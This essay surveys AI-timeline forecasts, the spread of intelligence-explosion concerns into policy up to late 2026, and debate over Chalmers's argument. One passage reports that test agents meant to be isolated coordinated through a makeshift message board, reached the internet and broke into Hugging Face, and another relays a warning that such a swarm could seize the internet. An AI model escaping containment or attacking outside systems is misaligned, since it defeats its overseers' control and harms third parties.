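The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) provides a cleaner test, because he looked at the largest computers instead of the cheapest. He argued that there would be superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. He estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second and expected the biggest machines to reach the higher figure between 2015 and 2024. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed it in 2018. The hardware arrived on time, but no AI in 2018 could do most of the intellectual work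 that people do. Bostrom hadn't claimed that superhuman AI would follow the hardware immediately. He discussed software separately, and hoped that neuroscience would reveal enough about how the brain learns for programmers to imitate it.

### Vinge and Solomonoff

Vernor Vinge first brought the singularity to a wide audience in 1983, in a short piece for *Omni* magazine. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* quotes his comparison of the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In the best-known passage, Vinge wrote only "soon" and did not give a year.

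In his 1993 essay, Vinge was much more definite, writing that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Charles Platt, another science fiction writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge accepted that "within thirty years" is ambiguous if the speaker can keep repeating it, so he added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

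The thirty years ended in March 2023 without a superhuman intelligence. A defender could say that the *means* existed by then and nobody had yet used them properly, but this defense is weak because it is hard to refute. The range is a better forecast, and it remains open until the end of 2030. Vinge did not say how confident he was in it, and "I'll be surprised" could mean nine chances in ten or two in three.

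Vinge also described what he would expect to see if he was wrong, which few other forecasters did. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". The speed of individual processors did stall in the middle of that decade, but his forecast survived this test because manufacturers put more processors on each chip and the amount of computation that a dollar bought kept rising. He also conceded that writing the software would probably involve many false starts, in which case machines smarter than people would not appear until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

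Ray Solomonoff, who had attended McCarthy's 1956 workshop, tried to calculate what would happen after that point. *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985) lists milestones ending with machines many times as capable as the whole community of computer scientists. If people keep buying such machines and use them to develop better computers, the price of computing falls faster, which lets people buy even more machine researchers. On paper, this growth becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

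The model forecasts acceleration only after machines can match the research community, so it gives a calendar date only if one supplies a guess for when that will happen. Machines have not reached that milestone, and the model remains untested.

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who built machines that read print aloud and recognise speech, has published more dated predictions than anyone else in this history. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he extrapolated the improvement of chess programs and expected one to beat the world champion by about the end of the century. Deep Blue did so in 1997. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, including that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted the singularity for 2045, and he kept the 2029 and 2045 dates in *The Singularity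 Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil used Moravec's method but added a larger theory, the "law of accelerating returns", which puts the evolution of life, the history of technology and the growth of computing on one accelerating course. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested this theory by imagining small changes to history. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed complex life by hundreds of millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have postponed the industrial revolution. If a law fixes the pace of all these things, much of what biologists and historians believe about accidents must be false. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the law is best read as a literary device. The narrower claim that computing power will keep growing exponentially passes the same test much more easily, because it is hard to imagine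 a recent history with a working technological civilisation in which computers did not improve.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were the first that could be checked. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers judged 27 per cent true, 15 per cent weakly true, 14 per cent weakly false and 32 per cent false. Armstrong and colleagues found the combined 42 per cent for true and weakly true impressive, because many of the statements were quite specific. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's view of his own record. Reviews he had commissioned credited him with 102 out of 108 predictions, and 127 out of 147.

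The same book's twenty-year predictions were less accurate. Later, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Many of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality, which Kurzweil expected people to use for ordinary conversation.

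Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a device costing a few thousand dollars would match the brain, which he put at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, two hundred times Moravec's figure. A blog post, *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), compared this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and could do 11 trillion, and found the desktop short by a factor of about a thousand. Graphics cards gave more computation per dollar even then, so the miss was probably smaller, but it was large on any reasonable count. A factor of a thousand is again ten doublings, so Kurzweil's 2019 machine might arrive ten to twenty years late, a large error in a date but a fairly ordinary one for this method.

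Kurzweil's two most famous dates are still open. The 2029 prediction has a proper test, because he made a public bet on it in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under their rules, each judge interviews the machine and each of three people for two hours. Language models have passed much shorter versions of the Turing test, but those results do not settle the bet. The 2045 prediction is harder to assess. Kurzweil chose that year because he calculated that the machine intelligence created annually would by then be about a billion times all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He based this figure on extrapolated operations per second, which count as intelligence only if programs make use of them all. People could therefore confirm the hardware in 2045 and still disagree about whether the singularity had happened.

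### Is it always twenty years away?

Individual records like these can mislead, because people remember the most striking forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, which two researchers had assembled for the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong converted each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint where someone gave a range. Forecasters' dates were commonly fifty years apart.

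The collection gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert, and 21 of those put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, a finding often repeated since.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument, not whether the person making it was an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared as both experts and non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while the AI theorist Marcus Hutter did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had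 made a mistake. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by occupation, most groups' predictions still clustered, but to different degrees. The share falling 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 per cent for researchers working specifically on general AI, 27 per cent for other AI researchers, and 13 per cent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

AI Impacts, the research project for which Grace was writing, had also cleaned the data. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, 65 predictions remain after the removal of duplicates, survey results and statements that were not about general AI. The table gives the median year from which each group, writing since 2000, thought AI more likely than not:

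| Group | People | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Researchers on general AI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The groups are tiny, so the exact years mean little. The gap between the two kinds of researcher is more interesting and has at least two possible explanations. People who work on general AI may know something their colleagues do not, or people who already expect it soon may be more likely to choose to work on it. AI Impacts also found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, which fits the contrast between the confident quotations of the 1960s and Michie's poll of 1972.

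Armstrong and Sotala's second argument against recent forecasts was that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the whole collection, so recent ones were probably no better. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this does not follow. If equal numbers of people in 1990, 2000 and 2010 predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, the failures by 2012 would be the ten-year predictions of 1990 and 2000 and the twenty-year predictions of 1990. No thirty-year prediction would have had time to fail. Failed predictions would therefore be shorter than average even if forecasters' habits never changed, so if they look like the full set, something must have changed. A better test is to compare older and newer predictions directly, and it shows that forecasters before and after 2000 expected AI about equally far in the future. Only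 the six predictions from before 1980 were clearly more optimistic.

Forecasts that stay twenty years ahead can be reasonable. Someone with no idea how many discoveries are still needed might say "twenty years" now and again in a decade, just as the expected wait for a radioactive atom to decay stays the same for as long as it hasn't decayed. But repeating the same forecast does suggest that the forecaster is learning little from events. Kurzweil, to his credit, has kept to 2029, which was thirty years away when he published it and is now three years away.

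A less charitable theory, which *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and in only 12 was the predicted date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero, whereas under the law young people would predict much longer waits than old people. Many forecasters did expect to live to see AI, since most people can hope for another twenty years, but they don't seem to have fitted the date to their lifespan.

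All these analyses share a weakness in the data. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions by origin and found that about 70 per cent came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists who had talked on mailing lists since the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He counts another 29 as "other", which makes 75, but the percentage is right if that figure should be 19. MIRI itself had ties to the mailing lists and to the website that published most of the interviews, so its searchers probably collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Agreement on a date about twenty years off is also weaker evidence when the forecasters read each other's work than when they work independently.

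### How much a missed date counts

Until someone builds the predicted machine, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong. This would be so whether the machine were one year away or impossible, so we can't infer from failed forecasts alone which is true. The forecasters' confidence matters more, as does whether people still use their methods.

Suppose that at the start of 1970 someone gives human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of never happening and spreads the other 90 per cent evenly over the next ninety years, one per cent for each. By the end of 2026, fifty-seven of those years have passed without it. Of the original hundred points, ten remain on "never" and thirty-three on the years to come. The chance of "never" has risen from 10 to 23 per cent. But the chance that it happens within the next ten years has also risen from 10 to 23 per cent. A person who reasons this way should become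 more sceptical and more alert at the same time. (Real evidence about what AI can do would shift these numbers much further than the passing of time.)

The failed forecasts count heavily against anyone who was nearly certain of an early date, and against the assumption that human-level intelligence follows soon after sufficiently powerful hardware. By Moravec's estimate that the brain does about 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the largest computers have had more than enough power since about 2005. Either the brain does considerably more than that, or software was the main thing missing for at least part of that time, or both. Someone who forecasts from hardware can accept this and add a delay for software, as Moravec eventually did, but nobody has a trend from which to calculate the delay.

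Several of the old forecasts will prove right or wrong in the next few years. Kurzweil's bet ends in 2029, Vinge's range at the end of 2030, and Bostrom's first third of the century in 2033. The deadlines for Kurzweil's singularity and Moravec's robots are later, in 2045 and 2050.

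## How did the idea reach governments and mainstream science?

In 2000 few established AI researchers were discussing an intelligence explosion in public. Those who did discuss it mostly knew each other from internet mailing lists, where programmers, students and a few philosophers argued about Vinge's singularity and how to respond to it. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that year with two backers. He wanted to hasten the singularity. Within a few years he concluded that a superintelligence would probably be disastrous unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute, which later became MIRI, turned to that problem.

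The institute had little standing in universities, but it attracted investors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met one of them, Peter Thiel, around the time of its 2010 Singularity Summit, and he invested in DeepMind, the company they were founding in London to build general AI. So some of the people who took the forecast most seriously were already starting AI companies while most academic researchers ignored or doubted it.

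### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI cited fears about AI among scientists and the public, and asked the panel whether these fears were justified and whether researchers needed guidelines. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, including David Waltz, who had made one of the few dated forecasts of human-level AI in the 1970s and 1980s.

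The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, after several months of emails and phone calls. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panellists treated these ideas as popular expectations, citing Kurzweil as the example of a utopian and robot films as the example of catastrophe. They suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and focusing on shorter-term problems. But some also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, so that people could judge how likely each was.

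The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, did not explain why the panel was sceptical, but they did comment on the pace of AI research. Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975, during a moratorium on some genetic research, because their field was moving dangerously fast. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI was in a very different position, and that its researchers openly called progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a reasonable basis for doubting that anything dramatic was close, but a poor one for judging what would happen if machines ever became good at AI research.

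### Bostrom's book and the open letters

Five years later Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), an academic book that examined how machines might pass human level, how quickly they might go beyond it and why people might fail to control them. It became a bestseller, which is rare for a philosophy book from a university press. Elon Musk recommended it and warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran a firm that funds start-ups, praised it on his blog early in 2015 and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December the two men helped found OpenAI.

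In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, published an open letter that many AI researchers signed. The letter asked only for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The attached research agenda quoted both the AAAI panel's scepticism and its request for further study.

In 2014 Horvitz and his wife endowed a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. In his memorandum on the study's topics, he asked what research could help people understand and address a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. But the BBC reported in January 2015 that he did not think people would lose control of AI.

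Public warnings became much more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, as well as Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported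 it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe.

These texts were about how capable machines might become and what harm they might do, so someone who expected steady progress rather than an intelligence explosion could sign all of them. Acceleration remained a topic for specialists, many of whom now took it seriously. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, cited a 2023 survey in which 53 per cent of machine-learning researchers thought an intelligence explosion at least 50 per cent likely. The question described AI automating most research and making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The AAAI panel had called such outcomes unlikely fourteen years before the survey, but the comparison is rough because the panel gave no numbers and the survey reached a different group of people.

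AAAI held another presidential panel, and AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) dates its report to March 2025. At least seven of the earlier panellists took part, and AAAI (2025) lists Horvitz and Selman among the members. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, the researchers consulted doubted that current approaches would lead to human-level AI. Their doubts concerned the method, and therefore the date, but left open how fast AI would advance if another method worked.

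### The warnings of 2026

The argument from acceleration became prominent in 2026. In July, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The same month the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its plan relied on the United States and China jointly and temporarily pausing the most advanced research. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and wanted the benefits without the risks.

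Also in July, OpenAI lost control of some of its systems. It was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AAAI panel had foreseen malware that could learn and reason, but had imagined criminals or hostile governments using it deliberately.

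This incident was one of two reasons that Amodei (2026) gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, for slowing the improvement of AI. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two would be well worth having. He also worried that within six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet. This forecast will be hard to disprove because it is only about what a swarm could do.

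Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

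Two weeks later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argued that AI could soon automate most AI research and that this might set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone. Its twenty-two authors included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was another, as was Sheila McIlraith, who had also sat on the 2009 panel.

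| | Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | Chan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | Graceful, but somewhat disappointing to researchers | AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it |
| An intelligence explosion | Overall scepticism | Possible, on preliminary and mixed evidence |
| Losing control of AI | Scepticism about any large-scale loss | A severe risk, greater if people oversee less of the research |
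| Advice | Reassure the public, work on nearer problems, define the term better | Monitor the companies, prepare ways to constrain automated research, prepare society |

The advice has almost reversed, from calming the public to alarming policymakers. But this doesn't show that Horvitz changed his mind, because both texts present a group's view and neither includes his own estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion is. He may have thought it unlikely in 2009 and still think so, while considering it likely enough to prepare for. He may equally have revised his view because AI had changed so much. Both texts recommend more research, and the 2026 paper supplies the definition that some of the 2009 panellists wanted.

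### What governments agreed to

On 29 September 2026, the day after the press reported the paper, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The companies may choose their own auditors, and there is no common testing method. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

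An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a definition within sixty days. The White House explained that today's systems had outgrown the old term. Since the American government was applying the new term to chatbots already in use, the name does not show that it had accepted the forecast of machines that far surpass the best humans. The accord's auditors would help with the first of Amodei's three steps, but none of the four layers limits how fast a company may automate its research.

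The White House used the same word after Trump met Xi Jinping in late September, when it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the summit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had used the ordinary term, "AI". The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

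Analysts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected modest results. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit might already have achieved about as much as relations allowed. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to slow down.

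### Who disagreed

Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", in words quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His argument is close to the dilemma that C. M. Cade described in 1966, in which no nation can risk holding back, and it hardly expresses scepticism about what AI will do. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to keep China behind. Amodei's own words give that reading some support, since he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead.

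Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, said in Paris in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He complained that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, though Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang argued that the safe way to develop a technology is in the open, where others can check it. This is a good argument if the main danger is hidden faults, but a weaker one if the danger is that anyone who can copy a powerful model can also misuse it.

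Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. By 2025 he was writing that superintelligence was in sight, that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, and that the right course was to give everyone a personal superintelligence. He therefore accepts much of the forecast but disputes that people should fear it. He and Huang signed the accord, which Zuckerberg called "a significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal reprinted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

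Other critics think the subject distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, answered the 2023 pause letter within days. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds obscures the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies, and that it makes machines seem responsible for what their owners do. Their objection concerns priorities, so it isn't evidence against an intelligence explosion. It is strongest if an explosion is very unlikely, and weaker against proposals such as outside auditors and compulsory incident reporting, which would help with present harms too. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues instead that society will absorb AI slowly.

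### Who gains from the prediction?

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture (using regulation to protect an established company from competitors). The first accusation arises because a warning that a product may soon outthink everyone is also good advertising, and the second because a rule that slows every company down helps the leader stay ahead.

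In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and that objection holds whether or not the forecast is true.

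A common reply to the charge that the idea is a marketing invention is that people with nothing to sell say the same. Hastings-Woodhouse, who accepts that companies have an incentive to exaggerate, makes this point about Hinton and Bengio. Only four of the twenty-two people who wrote the September paper listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. The reply is fair, and so is the point that Good published the idea in 1965, when there was nothing to market. But outsiders partly depend on the companies for recent evidence, because much of the data on how far AI has automated AI research exists only inside them. This is one reason Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports.

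The other reply is that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its principles, a claim Amodei (2026) made in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace progress generally. He also admitted a tension in his strategy, because a company can raise the industry's standards more easily when it is ahead, but being ahead makes everyone else go faster.

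On 2 December the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it is against its own interest, and that its standards are too low to justify the race it helps to drive. The critics have interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips when nobody slows down. A statement from either side is weak evidence if the speaker would make it whether or not it was true. Amodei's proposed speed limits would be somewhat better evidence of sincerity, since they would restrict Anthropic while it was ahead, but they would also stop its rivals from catching up quickly.

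## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold up?

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. A teacher who heard a discussion of this argument at Berkeley noticed that the same reasoning seems to work for schools, and the philosopher David Chalmers set out the parallel in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so by the same reasoning a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion".

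Good's argument has the same form as an argument for a teaching explosion, in which teachers train better teachers, who train better ones still. Nobody expects that to happen. We may be unable to train the first superteacher, a teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague may not turn out pupils who are 10 per cent better, and the brain limits how good any pupil can become. Good's argument therefore needs a further claim that holds for machines but not for teachers.

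### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to state everything the argument needs. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is therefore a demanding version of superintelligence. The argument runs:

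1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", such as wars and bans.

Chalmers's main reason for expecting AI was that the brain is a machine. If people can eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, he argued, the simulation will be as intelligent as the brain. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. In 2012 he gave this second argument a smaller role because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve on almost no planets, yet anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one where it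 did.

To get from AI to AI+, people need a method of making AI that they can easily extend. Having babies produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce geniuses. Chalmers conceded that brain simulation may have the same defect, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a cleverer brain. Brain simulation, his best argument for the first premise, therefore supports the second only indirectly, because simulated researchers, running fast and in large numbers, would have to discover some other method. Machine learning fits the second premise better, because people can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

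Good's argument takes us from AI+ to AI++. Each machine designs a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount, and enough of these steps add up to superintelligence. This requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis seems not to hold for teachers.

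Even if all the premises are true, they mostly show that superintelligence will arrive, not that it will arrive quickly. If each step took decades, the sequence would not be an intelligence explosion in the usual sense. To argue for speed, Chalmers added that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than brains. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing. Chalmers replied that this rate would add only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

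### What could stop it

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents people or machines from *using* a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. He deliberately kept the definition narrow, because if it included anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive unless there are defeaters would be trivially true.

Nuclear war would stop an intelligence explosion, as would running out of energy or money. People might also lose interest or ban the research, and AI+ systems might decline to build successors, because their designers made them that way or because being replaced was not in their interests. Chalmers considered these failures of motivation the most likely obstacles. The speed limits that Amodei proposed in 2026 would be an example. But when Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy,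 they agreed that the American government would probably not prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

Someone who expects a ban to work can still accept that an explosion would happen without one. Defeaters such as a ban therefore count against the word "unquestionably" but not against the claim that a sharp acceleration is possible.

### Improvement without an explosion

A sequence of machines can keep improving forever without becoming much more intelligent than the first. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 100 on some scale. In the table's first column of results, each successor is 10 per cent better than its maker. In the second, the gain is 10 per cent divided by the number of the generation, which gives 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent, and so on. In the last, the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on.

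| Generation | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 124.8 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 133.0 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 155.6 | 121.4 |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 166.7 | 121.4 |

When the gains halve, every machine is better than the one before, but none gets past about 121.4. The middle case has no ceiling, but doubling the starting figure takes more than 600 generations, and multiplying it by ten takes about six billion. The proportionality thesis is in effect the claim that the real world resembles the first column.

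Constant gains can be slow too. At 10 per cent every two years, a hundredfold improvement takes almost a century. To get an explosion, Chalmers supposed that each machine is also twice as fast as its maker. Each generation then takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. But if the gains halve with each generation, the machines still only approach a limit of 121.4, because the extra speed gets them there sooner without raising the limit. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion separately for reasons like this.

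Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that Chalmers's argument was unsound because a series of ever-smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum gain, so the increases cannot shrink toward zero. This answers the logical objection, but the conclusion then depends on whether real machines could keep making gains of that size. Chalmers more or less agreed. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

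He also argued that even if machines could never be much cleverer than the best people, hundreds of them might do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. This is a good point about acceleration, because machines stuck at 121.4 could still get through a century of research very quickly if the research consisted mainly of thinking.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, gives a reason why the gains might shrink. He supposes that the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and that a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can put in twice the team's effort, but that is only enough to design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40 per cent. The next gain is 19 per cent, and intelligence eventually levels off at double that of the first AI. The essayist Gwern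 quotes another version, presumably an earlier one, in which the same assumptions give a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as its maker, but the 40 per cent gain is correct.

Naam's ceiling depends on each machine starting the work afresh. If the machines build on what earlier ones learned, N² is the total effort that anyone has ever put in, and a machine of intelligence N adds to that total at a rate proportional to N:

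d(N²)/dt = N, so 2N × dN/dt = N, which gives dN/dt = ½

Intelligence then rises forever, but at a constant rate, so there is no explosion. An explosion would happen only if the problem were easier than Naam supposes, or if the effort grew faster than the intelligence of a single machine.

### Is intelligence one thing?

The argument so far treats intelligence as a single number, and many people doubt that it is one. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, a mind is good at the problems that its body and surroundings present, and most of what makes modern people capable lies outside their brains, in language, tools and institutions. He concluded that a better brain on its own would achieve little.

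*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar distinction between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technology. Roman engineers probably had brains about as good as ours, but they couldn't have built a telephone.

Chalmers had anticipated the first half of the objection and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs only some ability, perhaps programming, that makes systems with more of it proportionately better at creating systems with even more. If other abilities that people care about rise along with it, they will explode too.

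This reply works, but it requires believers to argue for each of those other abilities separately, because a program that writes ever-better programs may be no use for making peace. Chalmers thought the case was more plausible for science than for happiness. The objection therefore weakens Good's claim that machines would leave human intelligence behind in every area. It does much less to weaken the claim that AI research in particular could speed up, since that needs only the abilities AI research uses.

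Chalmers replied to similar critics that engineers can supply both a body and a culture, by putting an AI in a robot and surrounding it with other intelligent systems. His reply settles whether such machines could exist, but not how quickly they would improve, since slow experiments could still limit their pace.

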